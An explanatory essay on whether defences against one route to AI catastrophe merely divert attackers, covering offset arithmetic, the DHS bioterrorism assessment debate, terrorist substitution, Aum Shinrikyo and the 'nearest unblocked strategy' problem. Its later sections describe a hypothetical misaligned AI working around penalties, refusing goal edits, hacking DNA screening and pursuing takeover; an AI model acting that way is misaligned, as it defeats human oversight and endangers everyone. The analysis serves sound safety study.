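# Does blocking one route to AI catastrophe divert the danger to another?

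## What it means for a blocked route to be replaced by another

An AI catastrophe is a disaster on the scale of a whole society or the whole world in which artificial intelligence plays a central part. Someone might use an AI model to help engineer a pandemic, AI-run cyberattacks might bring down power grids and banks, or a small group that controls powerful AI systems might capture a government. Most defences address only one of these routes. For example, companies that make DNA to order can check each order for the sequences of dangerous viruses, which may do a lot to prevent an engineered pandemic but doesn't protect power grids from cyberattacks.

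How much a defence against one kind of attack lowers the total danger depends on what the would-be attacker does next. In an extreme case, vaccines, air filters and DNA screening might become so good that biological attack is impossible. A man who had spent two years planning to release a virus would still have his grievance, his savings and some laboratory skill. If he gave up, the defence would have prevented all the harm his plan would have done. But he might turn to poison gas, explosives or a cyberattack instead, and then the net reduction in harm would be smaller and may be zero.

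If he was relying on an AI model for help, he is a *misuser*, a person or group that deliberately uses AI to cause harm. The increase in his ability from using the AI is called *uplift*. But the agent behind the plan might also be a *misaligned AI*, an AI system that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Controlling the world would help with many goals, so much of the worry about misaligned AI concerns *takeover*, in which an AI or a group of AIs gains control of the world against human wishes. Causing a pandemic would be one way to weaken the people who might resist. If the AI couldn't cause one, it could still try to break into military networks or talk officials into handing over power. The worry is greatest for a *superintelligence*, an AI far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task.

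### Routes and barriers

A *route* is a sequence of steps by which a human attacker or an AI could bring about a catastrophe. A *route-specific barrier* is a defence that stops one route and leaves the others open, as a perfect vaccine would. A *shared barrier* is a defence at a step that every route needs. For example, a terrorist cell needs its members to keep quiet whatever weapon it chooses, so an informer endangers its plan whether it uses a virus or a bomb. Similarly, a misaligned AI needs computers to run on and, presumably, some time when nobody notices what it is doing.

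By definition, switching routes does not get anyone past a shared barrier, so the debate is about route-specific barriers. But it is hard to tell whether a barrier is shared, because that depends on the full list of routes, which nobody has. Suppose an AI company trains its model to refuse every request for help with mass violence. The refusals stand in the way of all the plans of a person who has only that model, until he finds an *open-weight model* (one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter) that will do the same work.

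*Substitution* means taking another route because the first has become blocked or harder. Criminologists, who have long studied it in thieves and burglars, call it *displacement*. Sometimes the opposite happens, and a defence also reduces attacks it wasn't meant to prevent, perhaps because offenders overestimate how far it reaches. Criminologists call this *diffusion of benefits*.

### How much of the harm comes back

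People can easily confuse how many attackers switch routes with how much harm they do after switching. The *diversion rate* is the fraction of blocked attempts that attackers make again by another route. A barrier reduces the expected harm from the route it blocks, and the *offset* is the fraction of that reduction that returns as added harm through other routes.

Suppose attackers would make n attempts on route 1, each with a chance p₁ of success and a harm h₁ if it succeeds. The expected harm is n × p₁ × h₁. A barrier now closes the route. A fraction d₂ of the attempts moves to route 2, a fraction d₃ to route 3, and so on; these fractions add up to the diversion rate. On each new route j the attempts succeed with chance pⱼ and do harm hⱼ, so n × dⱼ × pⱼ × hⱼ comes back that way. Sum over all the other routes, divide by what the barrier took away, and n cancels:

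offset = (d₂p₂h₂ + d₃p₃h₃ + …) ÷ (p₁h₁)

If blocked attackers switch to another route at the same rate, a barrier that stops half of the attempts has the same offset as one that stops all of them, because the harm removed and the harm returned are both halved.

Suppose attackers would make ten attempts on route 1, each with a 20% chance of causing 100 units of harm, for 200 expected units in all. If a barrier stops all ten, the expected harm that remains depends on where the attackers go instead.

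| Attempts that divert | Chance of success on the new route | Harm per success | Expected harm that returns | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 10% | 50 | 30 | 15% |
| 10 of 10 | 10% | 50 | 50 | 25% |
| 10 of 10 | 19% | 100 | 190 | 95% |
| 6 of 10 | 20% | 200 | 240 | 120% |

In the case with a 25% offset, every attacker switches, but the barrier keeps three quarters of its value because the alternative is much worse for the attackers. When the alternative is almost as good, the same diversion rate removes nearly all of the benefit. So even solid evidence that attackers switch is not enough to show that a barrier was useless, because that also depends on what they switch to.

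An offset above 100% means that the barrier has made things worse. This can happen if the attackers preferred route 1 for a reason other than the harm it does, such as knowing the technique, and the barrier pushes them to a more destructive route they would not otherwise have used. Diffusion of benefits has the opposite effect, and the formula has no term for it. Where it occurs, the barrier removes more harm than route 1 carried, and one would have to subtract the extra from the offset.

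The formula is simpler for AI takeover. If every route ends with an AI in control of the world, the harm is roughly the same on each and cancels out. By contrast, a misuser who has to use a bomb instead of a plague does less damage even when he succeeds. An AI that gains nothing by giving up will presumably try again every time, which makes the diversion rate 1. This leaves p₂ ÷ p₁, the chance of success on the best remaining route divided by the chance on the blocked one.

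Whether a blocked route counts as replaced also depends on the period measured. An attacker who needs four years to learn a new method would seem to have given up after one year, but would have switched methods within ten.

### Random hazards and attackers who choose

The fractions d₂, d₃ and so on are inputs to the formula. How they arise depends on what kind of thing is causing the harm.

Suppose a town has a 30% chance of a serious flood and a 28% chance of a serious earthquake over the next fifty years. The expected number of disasters is 0.58. A perfect flood wall would not change the chance of an earthquake, so it would lower the expected number by the full 0.30, to 0.28.

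Now suppose the 30% and the 28% are the chances of success on two routes open to one attacker, who will make one attempt and wants only to succeed. He takes the 30% route. If a barrier closes it, he takes the 28% route, so the barrier lowers his chance of success by only two percentage points. The offset is 28 ÷ 30, or about 93%. In general, when an agent picks its best option, closing that option lowers its chance of success only by the gap between the best option and the second best.

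Barriers against such an attacker therefore cannot be valued one at a time. Suppose there is a third route with a 5% chance of success. Blocking only the 30% route lowers the attacker's chance by two points, and blocking only the 28% route does not lower it at all, because he would have taken the 30% route anyway. Blocking both lowers it by 25 points. A planner who tested each barrier separately would build neither, although together they remove most of the risk. A shared barrier that halves the chance of success on every route lowers the attacker's chance from 30% to 15%, and he cannot avoid it by switching routes.

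This arithmetic holds only for an attacker who can use either route, knows the odds, cares about nothing but success and loses nothing by changing plans. Human attackers meet none of these conditions perfectly, and how far terrorists have switched methods is a historical question. The corresponding worry in writing on AI safety is about the *nearest unblocked strategy*, the option most like the forbidden one among those the prohibition doesn't cover.

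### The American bioterrorism assessment of 2006

In the 2000s, the US government faced the practical question of whether to treat an attacker as a hazard like a flood or as someone who makes choices. A presidential directive of April 2004 required the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to assess biological threats every two years to guide federal spending on biodefence. The department finished its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment in 2006. *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) describes how the contractor, Battelle Memorial Institute, used an event tree, a diagram that branches at each step of an imagined attack, from the decision to attack, through choosing a target and choosing and obtaining a pathogen, to the casualties. Dozens of experts on biological weapons supplied probabilities for the branches. The analysts multiplied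 the probabilities along each path and combined the result with the harm at its end to rank 28 biological agents by risk, 27 of them natural and one a drug-resistant form of anthrax.

Event trees come from the study of engineering failures and natural hazards, such as reactor accidents and storms. Reinforcing a pipe does not make the valve beside it more likely to stick. In the 2006 assessment, the terrorist's choice of pathogen was also a branch with a set probability. If the country buys enough anthrax vaccine for everyone, the calculated harm on the anthrax branches falls, but the probability that a terrorist picks plague stays the same until someone asks the experts for a new estimate. Using the tree that way therefore assumes an offset of zero.

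DHS had asked the National Research Council, the working arm of the US National Academies, to review the method. The review committee, led by Gregory Parnell, a systems engineer at West Point, published its findings in *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008). It criticized mathematical mistakes and needless complexity, but its more basic objection was that the method treated terrorists' decisions exclusively as random variables. The National Research Council argued that this approach suits natural disasters, but that the probability of an intelligent adversary taking some course of action "should be an output of analysis, not an input". The committee advised DHS to correct the faults before basing decisions on the assessment.

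Parnell and four other members of the committee illustrated the point with the attacks of 11 September 2001. Experts would have put a small probability on al-Qaeda choosing the World Trade Center and another on its using airliners as the weapon. Parnell and colleagues note that multiplying the two would have made the risk look insignificant. This does not seem the best way to make the case, because any one fully specified attack really is improbable beforehand, and an analyst who adds up thousands of them can still arrive at a large total. The event tree goes wrong when the defences change, because its probabilities stay fixed when the attacker's choices should change.

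In place of fixed probabilities the committee proposed models in which the attacker sees the defences and then decides. The National Research Council's *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, a chapter of the same report, sets out three. One keeps the event tree but turns each terrorist decision into a point at which the attacker takes the branch with the greatest expected damage. Another uses game theory and treats the damage as uncertain. The remaining one, which specialists at the Naval Postgraduate School adapted from military planning, has three moves. DHS picks a set of defences d, so large that the attacker is bound to notice them. The attacker looks at them and picks the attack a that does the most damage. The defender then limits the damage with whatever measures m the earlier spending has made available. DHS has to find the defences that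 solve

min over d, max over a, min over m: damage(d, a) − mitigation(d, a, m)

The "max" in the middle represents complete substitution. Whatever DHS protects, the attacker moves to the most damaging option that his money and skill still allow. The committee conceded that this is a very conservative way to plan, but thought good management requires it. It also pointed out that a terrorist who wants something other than maximum deaths will do less harm than the calculation predicts.

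DHS (2008), replying to a draft of the report, denied that it had ignored the intelligence of terrorists. It said the intelligence analysts who supplied the probabilities had discussed terrorists' aims and ways of deciding, and had taken them into account in their estimates. By the department's account, committee member Stephen Pollock had said at a meeting in February 2007 that this was entirely possible. DHS also criticised the proposed models as worst-case planning, because they assume a terrorist who knows which choices early in a plot will lead to the most deaths. It argued that a biological attack has many steps whose effects are hard to foresee, and that even the US government, after a decade of work on consequence modelling, could not always foresee them. A realistic model would need the attacker's "perceived consequences", the harm he *thinks* each option would do, and DHS said nobody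 had data on that. It added that a simpler decision analysis, run alongside the event tree in 2006, had confirmed 75% to 80% of the priorities. It did agree to look into further models, with work planned from the 2009 fiscal year.

The reply is reasonable about which pathogen a terrorist group would choose today. Analysts who know the group well may estimate this fairly, with its aims and cunning already taken into account. But the assessment was supposed to guide spending on defences, which requires knowing which pathogen the group would choose after the money has gone into stopping its favourite. An estimate made under the old defences does not cover that later choice. The agreement between the two methods in 2006 does not help much either, since both ranked the agents under the defences of the time. Parnell and his four colleagues wrote that the department's updated assessment of 2008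 would not have changed the committee's view of the method.

Parnell, Smith and Moxley (2009), in *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis*, compared the two approaches on an illustrative bioterrorism problem. In their own model, the defender acts first, then the attacker, then the defender again, but the model keeps probabilities for things the attacker does not control, such as whether the authorities detect the attack and how many people it kills. Parnell said in Newswise's *Risk Analysts Propose New Ways to Assess Terrorist Risk* (2009) that treating the adversary's decisions as uncertain hazards "can provide a different risk ranking and may underestimate the risk". The data were notional, so the exercise shows that the ranking can change, but not how much the real 2006 ranking would have changed. That is compatible with the department's 75% to 80%. Parnell, Smith and Moxley also kept probabilities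 for judging what adversaries are capable of, where targets are vulnerable and what an attack would do.

Barry Ezell, who had helped to poll risk experts for the department's reply, continued the argument in the journals with colleagues, maintaining that probabilities for terrorism are conditional on present knowledge, just as probabilities for natural hazards are. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, answered that an attacker may act on knowledge the defender lacks, and on knowledge of the defender's own analysis. Suppose that experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood and the attacker sees the list. He avoids the top two because the defender will have prepared for them and the bottom two because they probably won't work, so he carries out the third. The ranking is then wrong because the attacker saw it, whereas an earthquake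 does not change in response to a forecast.

The paper's main example does not depend on a leak. An attacker has the resources for only one of two plans, either of which would kill a million people if it succeeded. Plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has a 60% chance. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, which cuts the deaths from it to 100,000, or lightly against both, which cuts the deaths from either to 200,000. If the attacker has only those odds to go on, he will choose B, so heavy protection against B looks best. Now suppose he can find out beforehand whether B would work, and turns to A if it would not, which happens with probability 0.4. Heavy protection against B then saves 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives on average, while light protection against both saves 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000. Light protection saves more because it also covers the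 cases where the attacker switches to A, which he does because B would have failed anyway and not because the defender blocked it.

In the same example, the rule that closing a route lowers the chance of success only by the gap between the best and second-best routes holds for an attacker who must choose a plan on the initial odds. He succeeds 60% of the time, or 30% if plan B is closed. An attacker who can first find out whether B will work succeeds 72% of the time, because he can switch to A if it won't. Closing B lowers his chance by 42 percentage points, rather than the 30 expected under the rule, and closing A, the worse plan, lowers it by 12 rather than zero. So a barrier can considerably reduce a clever and well-informed attacker's chance of success if he is still unsure which of his routes will work and can find out before he has to choose.

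DHS had a stronger argument than the committee about what an attacker knows. It thought it unrealistic that any terrorist group could work out in advance which choices would do the most harm, because such groups had few experts and no models of their own for predicting consequences. For the groups of 2008, it was probably right. Its reasoning would apply less well to someone misusing a capable AI model, and least well to a superintelligence, which would by definition be better than the people who built the defences at nearly every kind of forecasting they had used.

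## The view that human attackers switch only in part

In the models that the National Research Council's committee proposed, a blocked attacker moves to the most damaging option his money and skill allow. People who think that human attackers switch only in part believe those limits are severe. A terrorist who can't make a plague may well try something else, but he will probably be worse at it or kill far fewer people with it, so the barrier keeps most of its value.

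### Attackers on a budget

Economists came to the question through aircraft hijackings, which William Landes studied in a 1978 article that *Economics and Terrorism* calls pioneering. Walter Enders and Todd Sandler later extended the approach to other kinds of attack. These economists treat a terrorist group much like a business. It has a fixed stock of money, people and weapons, and it chooses the mix of attacks it thinks will serve its aims best, given the expense and risk of capture each type involves. Metal detectors at airports make hijackings riskier, so the group carries out fewer of them and more of something else. When one type of attack becomes riskier or more expensive, Enders explained in Bocchino's *For Terrorists, It's All About Resources*, "rational terrorists will substitute into other similar types of attacks".

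Suppose a group has 12 units of resources to use in a year. A hijacking takes 3 units and is worth 5 to the group, in ransom, publicity or whatever else it wants. A kidnapping takes 2 units and is worth 3. Hijacking therefore yields about 1.67 of value per unit and kidnapping yields 1.5, so the group carries out four hijackings, worth 20 in total. New airport security then doubles the resources needed for a hijacking to 6 units. The group now does best with six kidnappings, worth 18.

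The group has moved all its effort from hijacking to kidnapping, and the number of attacks has gone up from four to six. But the group is worse off, because it could have carried out six kidnappings all along and preferred the four hijackings. In this example, the six kidnappings are worth only a tenth less to it than the hijackings were.

That is a loss by the group's own standards, but those standards may have little to do with the harm to everyone else. If six kidnappings kill more people than four hijackings would have, the offset is above 100%.

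Groups that use several methods at once may switch less than the example suggests. A higher price for hijackings makes kidnappings look cheap by comparison, but it also makes the group poorer, since the same budget now buys less, and a poorer group will usually cut back on kidnappings as well. Economists combine the two effects in the Slutsky equation:

ε = σ − α × η

Here ε is the percentage change in kidnappings when the price of hijackings rises by 1%. The first term, σ, is what that change would be if the group's budget rose enough to offset the higher price. The share of the budget spent on hijackings is α, and η is the percentage by which kidnappings increase when the budget grows by 1%. If σ is 0.8, α is 0.5 and η is 1, then ε is 0.3, and a 10% rise in the price of hijackings increases kidnappings by only 3%. If σ is instead 0.3, ε is −0.2, and kidnappings fall along with hijackings.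 Enders and Sandler (1995), in *Terrorism*, allow for both possibilities, treating some kinds of attack as substitutes and others as complements.

Enders told Bocchino that defensive policies "do little to thwart terrorism", because terrorists look for the weakest link. He preferred freezing their funds and reducing their numbers, which are shared barriers because they make every kind of attack harder. But he based this view on what he and Sandler had measured after airports installed metal detectors, and the budget model by itself is compatible with almost any amount of switching. In that model, the amount depends mostly on σ, which is large when two methods suit the group about equally well.

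### Skills and motives that belong to one kind of crime

Criminologists have thought harder about what makes a method suit an offender. Geoffrey Barnes describes an older, "hydraulic" view that offenders are almost compelled to commit crimes, so someone who finds one opportunity closed nearly always takes another. Cornish and Clarke (1987), in *Understanding Crime Displacement*, started instead from the offender's choices. They introduced the term "choice-structuring properties" for the features of a type of crime that attract a particular person or put him off. These include the skill, accomplices and equipment it needs, the likely payoff and punishment, and whether he will have to face his victim.

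On this view, an offender who is blocked from one crime will switch to another only if it has most of the features that drew him to the first. A shoplifter who finds guards in all his usual shops could in principle take up armed robbery, but he would need a gun and the nerve to point it at someone, and he would risk a much longer sentence. If he liked shoplifting because he could do it alone and never had to threaten anybody, robbery would offer him only the money. In *Displacement*, Hesseling reviewed 55 empirical studies and concluded that switching is not inevitable and, where it happens, is only partial.

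Rossmo and Summers (2017), in *Offender Decision-Making*, interviewed 200 people in Texas who were in jail or on probation, each with at least three convictions for crimes such as burglary, car theft, shoplifting and robbery. The interviewers went through lists of security measures and asked what the offenders would do about each. When a measure would have affected them at all, the offenders said they would give up in only 13% of cases. They said they would go to a different place in about half of the cases and pick a different target in about a quarter.

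Very few offenders said they would switch to a different type of crime. When interviewers described imaginary situations and removed each option as the offender chose it, only 4% of the choices were for a different type of crime, mostly less serious ones such as shoplifting or drug dealing. The offenders generally expected switching to take more effort and carry more risk for about the same reward, and most gave up after enough of their options were removed.

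These interviews give some support to both sides. A burglar moves easily from one house to the next because both call for the same skills. Similarly, someone who can work with dangerous viruses may find it fairly easy to replace one virus with another, so a vaccine against a single virus may only divert them to a different one. Moving from viruses to cyberattacks would take different skills, as moving from burglary to tax fraud would. Partial switching is therefore most plausible when a barrier blocks a whole kind of attack.

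Rossmo and Summers also found that the type of barrier mattered. In 126 of the 131 cases in which an offender explained why he would give up, the reason was fear of arrest or identification. Extra effort was more likely to make him switch. If would-be bioterrorists are at all similar, a DNA company that refuses a suspicious order will deter them less than one that also tells the police. That similarity is very uncertain, because many of these offenders stole to pay for drugs or rent and could meet that need by stealing almost anything.

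Someone with a more unusual aim may have fewer alternatives. In *Out-of-distribution Bioattacks* (jefftk 2023), Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting new pathogens, worries about people who believe the planet would be better off without humans. He thinks they probably wouldn't be interested in smaller attacks, which would cause suffering without achieving their goal. If a barrier stopped such a person from starting a pandemic, they would have no reason to build a bomb instead. Their diversion rate would be close to zero unless they knew of another way to kill everyone.

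### The argument from scale

Even if every blocked attacker switched to bombs or poison gas, a barrier against pandemics might keep nearly all its value. A bomb kills people near it, so killing ten times as many people usually takes about ten times as much explosive or as many bombs. Attackers also have to get poison gas to each victim. But people infected with a contagious virus pass it on to others the attackers never went near, so the death toll can grow far out of proportion to the attackers' effort.

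Kaufman compares the deadliest terrorist attack, on 11 September 2001, which killed about 3,000 people, with the Black Death, which killed between 75 and 200 million. Suppose an attempt to start a pandemic has a 1 in 100 chance of killing 10 million people, or 100,000 expected deaths. If a barrier stops the attempt and the attackers instead carry out an attack as deadly as 11 September, with no chance of failure, those 3,000 deaths offset 3% of the expected lives saved. A more typical terrorist attack would offset a small fraction of that.

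But the answer depends heavily on the 1 in 100 chance. If the group's real chance of starting the pandemic was 1 in 10 million, its attempt carried one expected death, and a barrier that turned it towards bombs would have made things much worse. So the argument works only if small groups have a realistic chance of causing a pandemic. Past attacks don't show that they do. By Kaufman's count, the deadliest biological attack by an individual or small group, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. He expects this to change, since such an attack requires less and less knowledge and fewer resources, partly because of AI.

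The argument also depends on the fallback being a weapon like a bomb. Malicious software can copy itself between computers, and a group that captured a government could use its army. Attackers who could fall back on either would not face the limit that makes bombs and gas so much less deadly than a pandemic. But most people with the skills to attempt an engineered virus probably could not fall back on either, which is again the criminologists' point.

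### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, is the best-documented group to have moved from biological weapons to another kind. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* describes how it grew from a Tokyo yoga studio in the mid-1980s to about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995, with some two dozen properties there and offices in the United States, Germany and Russia. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, recruited doctors, lawyers and scientists from Japan's top universities as his closest aides, according to ABC News' *30 years after deadly Tokyo subway gassing*. In 1990 the cult spent millions of dollars on a parliamentary election and won hardly any votes. Asahara had long predicted an apocalypse that his followers would survive, and after the defeat he seems to have decided to start it himself.

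Early that year his followers sprayed what they hoped was botulinum toxin near the Japanese parliament, Narita airport and two American naval bases. Nobody seems to have fallen ill, and the police did not notice. In 1992 the cult started again, this time with anthrax, which it released in Tokyo in 1993. Later that year it went back to botulinum toxin. These attacks harmed nobody either.

Aum had been working on chemical weapons at the same time, "ultimately as a substitute" for the biological ones, according to Bleek. On 27 June 1994 members released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto, killing 8 people, and on 20 March 1995 they released it on the Tokyo subway. *25 Years After the Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks*, by Japan's Public Security Intelligence Agency, puts the Tokyo toll at 13 dead and more than 5,800 injured. A more recent Jiji Press article, *Tokyo Sarin Attack Victims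 Remembered on 31st Anniversary*, puts it at 14 dead and more than 6,000 injured. ABC News reports that the cult killed 27 people in all its attacks, including murders by more ordinary means.

Much of what outsiders know about Aum Shinrikyo's weapons programmes comes from interviews with senior members, some of them on death row, for a study led by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, *Aum Shinrikyo*, second edition, 2012). Danzig explained the difference between the chemical and biological programmes by saying that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas a properly trained chemist can follow a recipe (quoted in CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). The head of the biological programme had done doctoral studies in virology but had little practical experience with bacteria. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological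 Weapons Program*, likewise stresses that the cult failed despite impressive resources, dedicated staff and high motivation.

Aum is good evidence that skills are specific to a method and that money doesn't easily replace them. It is also good evidence that a determined group switches methods, and if any group had a diversion rate of 1, Aum did. It bought assault rifles and a military helicopter from the former Soviet Union, acquired land in Australia where it meant to look for uranium, and kept trying despite years of failure.

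The deaths only partly support the argument from scale. Sarin killed about twenty people, while a successful pandemic might have killed millions. But Aum was never close to causing a pandemic, since neither anthrax nor botulinum toxin spreads from person to person as flu does. Its biological attacks killed nobody, so sarin, the fallback, was the more dangerous route.

The cult switched because its biological weapons failed, not because a defence had closed the biological route. If a defence had closed it in 1990, the cult might have put the same people and money into sarin earlier, and the defence would have saved no lives from the biological attacks, which killed no one. Asahara came to suspect that the Americans had exaggerated the danger of bioterrorism to lure groups like his into wasting their time. Bleek doubts that they did, but the biological programmes probably did use up some effort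 that could have gone into a weapon that worked.

Fear of a police raid once made Aum stop work on both chemical and biological weapons, so it acted as a shared barrier, though an accidental and temporary one. In the autumn of 1990 police arrested three of the cult's leaders for fraud over a land purchase. The police knew nothing about the weapons, but the cult expected a raid and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities. It did not revive the biological programme until 1992.

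### Patient groups and states

Aum was often inept, and Bleek warns that later groups may be less so. Kaufman expects some of the people he worries about to be careful, highly capable and willing to work in secret for years. A group with enough time can train specialists in a second method, and with enough money it can run several programmes at once and use whichever succeeds. A state may already employ virologists, weapons chemists and hackers, so closing one route hinders it very little. The argument from scale may not hold for states either, because some could fall back on nuclear weapons.

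Part of the reply is that groups like this have been much rarer than people feared. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) notes that after Aum's attacks, several senior public figures and political scientists predicted a mass-casualty attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. Nearly three decades after the Tokyo attack, the anthrax letters still held the record for biological attacks by small groups. But a few decades without a mass-casualty attack can't rule out attacks that happen once a century.

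A better reply is that patience and money don't remove the need for secrecy. One study listed in the University of Alabama's *Working Papers > Terrorism*, a collection of research by Enders and his co-authors, models a terrorist network that must trade security against communication. Members who rarely talk to each other are harder for police to trace, but they also find it harder to carry out anything complicated. A group that trains a second team of specialists, or runs three weapons programmes instead of one, has more people who might talk and more purchases that someone might notice. So the groups most able to switch would also be among the most exposed to informers.

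States can protect their secrets much better, and the usual reply is that they would be deterred. Enemies could strike a government's cities and economy, and a contagious virus could spread back into the country that released it. Deterrence may well explain why states would be reluctant to start a pandemic, but it doesn't support the claim that they switch only in part, because a state that had decided to attack anyway could probably change methods without much difficulty.

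The reply about secrecy is also weaker for an expert working alone, who has no accomplices to inform on him. Instead, his training limits his ability to switch. Without help, a virologist who found the biological route closed would have to learn another field before he could do comparable harm.

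## The view that a superintelligent AI goes around any single barrier

A superintelligence, unlike the virologist, could switch routes without first learning another field. Many people who worry about such an AI think closing one route would do almost nothing. Much of their reasoning comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI.

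### Banning heroin and getting cocaine

Yudkowsky presents his version of the problem in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on Arbital, an online reference work that dealt largely with AI safety. Suppose an AI picks whichever option scores highest by its goals, and its programmers dislike that option, X. They add a penalty meant to rule X out. The AI then picks the best remaining option, which may well be X′, the option most like X that the penalty doesn't cover.

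Suppose an AI scores giving people heroin at 95, giving them cocaine at 94 and telling them jokes at 10. If the programmers put a penalty of 100 on heroin, cocaine becomes the top option, and jokes still score far lower. Cocaine scores highly for the same reason heroin did, so the programmers should expect the replacement to resemble what they penalized.

The article's example is an AI with the goal of making humans happy. At first it tells funny jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. Encouraged, the programmers give it more computing power, and it begins planning to give people heroin. They notice in time and add a penalty. Each time the AI gets a little smarter, it thinks of something else.

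| Round | What the AI plans | What the programmers then penalise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Give people heroin | The AI giving humans heroin |
| 2 | Give them cocaine | Each drug on the official list of prohibited drugs |
| 3 | Invent a new happiness drug that isn't on the list | The AI forcing any psychoactive drug on people |
| 4 | Build a separate machine to give out heroin | Any machine forcing heroin on people |
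| 5 | Pay humans to give out the heroin | Anyone giving people happiness drugs against their will |
| 6 | Advertise heroin so that people take it willingly | AIs persuading humans to use drugs |
| 7 | Alter human brains to produce opiates of their own | Nothing, because the AI no longer lets anyone edit its goals |

After the sixth penalty, the AI goes back to the garbage and the problem seems solved. It thinks of the seventh plan only when it is too capable for the programmers to correct. Each penalty worked against the options the AI could think of at the time, so testing it before it got smarter would not have revealed the seventh plan. Yudkowsky takes this as a reason to distrust fixes that only make today's system behave well.

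According to the article, this pattern is likely under three conditions. The AI must search for options by their consequences, or in some similar way, so that whatever made X attractive also makes similar options attractive. The domain must be rich, meaning nobody can be sure of having described all those similar options. And humans must be unable to specify exactly what they value, since otherwise they could tell the AI to avoid everything of low value.

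Tic-tac-toe is not a rich domain, because if a program is penalized for playing in the centre, its programmers can check the other eight squares and confirm that none of them serves the same strategic purpose. Chess is rich, but its rules define checkmate exactly, so programmers don't have to keep patching a chess program's definition of winning. Even the tic-tac-toe exception holds only if the program can't act outside the game. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) imagines a program that turns its own circuits into a radio, gets onto the internet and pays a bystander to punch its opponent.

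### Other designs and better patches

Paul Christiano, another researcher on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend), agreed with most of this in a comment under the Arbital article, but he read it as a case against one kind of design, an AI that maximises an explicit goal in any way its programmers haven't thought to forbid. He thought this design looked "totally doomed" and didn't expect sensible people to build it. He preferred designs such as approval-directed agents, which choose the action their overseer would rate most highly. Yudkowsky replied that he expected these agents, once someone worked out the details, to end up searching a rich space for the maximum of something too.

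Christiano was closer to right about how companies would build AI. They train language models on examples and ratings, rather than writing out a goal and a list of forbidden methods. They still penalise bad behaviours as they find them, and experiments are needed to show whether those behaviours come back in another form.

The AI's design matters less for barriers in the world, because a misaligned AI has by definition ended up with the wrong goals somehow. But it still matters whether the AI chooses actions by their consequences. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) imagines a machine made of a huge number of if-then reflexes that reliably tidies a house. She would not expect it to find a strange new way into the kitchen if someone locked the door. However, it is hard to see how such a machine could take over the world. Her point is therefore a reason to think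 we are less likely to face an AI that is trying to take over, but it does not much change what such an AI would do about a barrier.

Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician who works on AI safety, hoped that an AI could learn from its patches. Suppose a cleaning robot rushes its work and breaks a white vase. Its owners forbid it to break white vases, so it breaks a blue one, then a red one. Armstrong wanted the robot to work out what the growing list of prohibitions had in common. Given enough varied examples, an AI might even infer a rule nobody had given it, such as not imprisoning small children. He wasn't sure this would work, because the AI might learn to manipulate the person giving the examples instead.

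The Arbital article doubts that any set of examples made by humans could cover everything they care about. It suggests confining an AI to kinds of plan that humans have approved, rather than letting it do anything they haven't forbidden. Armstrong's idea seems more promising now that AI systems learn so much from examples, but it only helps with an AI that adopts the prohibition as its own. A misaligned AI could understand that people who stockpile vaccines would also object to a cyberattack, and carry one out anyway.

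### From forbidden goals to barriers in the world

A penalty in an AI's goals changes what the AI wants, so the AI with a penalty on heroin no longer wants to give anyone heroin. Vaccines and DNA screening leave an AI's goals unchanged. If a vaccine ruins an AI's plan to take over by means of a pandemic, the AI still wants to take over. It can look for another route or attack a barrier directly, perhaps by hacking the computers that screen DNA orders. In that respect a barrier is weaker than a penalty. But a penalty fails as soon as the AI finds something its wording doesn't cover, whereas an air filter's ability to remove a virus doesn't depend on wording.

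The condition about values also no longer matters much. People know fairly precisely what they want to avoid, which is an AI controlling the world, just as chess players know what checkmate is. But they can't foresee all the ways it might happen.

Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko, which designed fleets for a naval war game, is an early case of a program getting around barriers that were outside its goals. It found that warships could serve as fuel tenders and trade places with damaged ships at the front. The tournament directors changed the rules for 1982 to make this slower. By Lenat's account, the changes created more loopholes than they closed, including one in which a damaged ship sank itself to avoid making the fleet less agile.

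A war game has written rules that a program can search, and a failed design costs nothing. To carry the argument over to a takeover of the real world, one needs these premises:

1. Many different routes would each be enough for a takeover.
2. The defenders can't list them all.
3. The AI is better than the defenders at finding them.
4. When its best route closes, the AI can afford the next-best one, and that one is nearly as likely to succeed.
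5. Nobody stops the AI between one attempt and the next.

Suppose an AI has found 20 routes. The best has a 90% chance of success, and each of the others is two percentage points worse than the one before. The defenders have thought of 12 and closed them completely. If those 12 are a random selection, the best remaining route will on average rank between second and third of the original 20, so closing more than half of the routes will lower the AI's chance of success only from 90% to about 87%.

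But suppose each route is only half as likely to work as the one before it, so the second has a 45% chance and the third 22.5%. The same 12 barriers then lower the AI's chance to about 52% on average. The AI still has eight routes that nobody else has thought of, but most of them are unlikely to work. So barriers may greatly lower the chance of success even for an AI that is much better at finding routes, if each route is much less likely to work than the one before.

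The argument also depends on the premise that nobody stops the AI between attempts. In the happiness story, the programmers catch the AI six times and let it carry on with edited goals. People who caught an AI planning a pandemic might turn it off instead. If every failed attempt had an even chance of leading to a shutdown, the AI would reach a third attempt only a quarter of the time. But an AI that knows about a barrier can avoid it without a failed attempt. Governments announce their vaccine programmes, so a superintelligence could read about them and start with an open route. The premise therefore matters most for barriers that the AI doesn't know about or has misjudged.

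### Predicting the win without the moves

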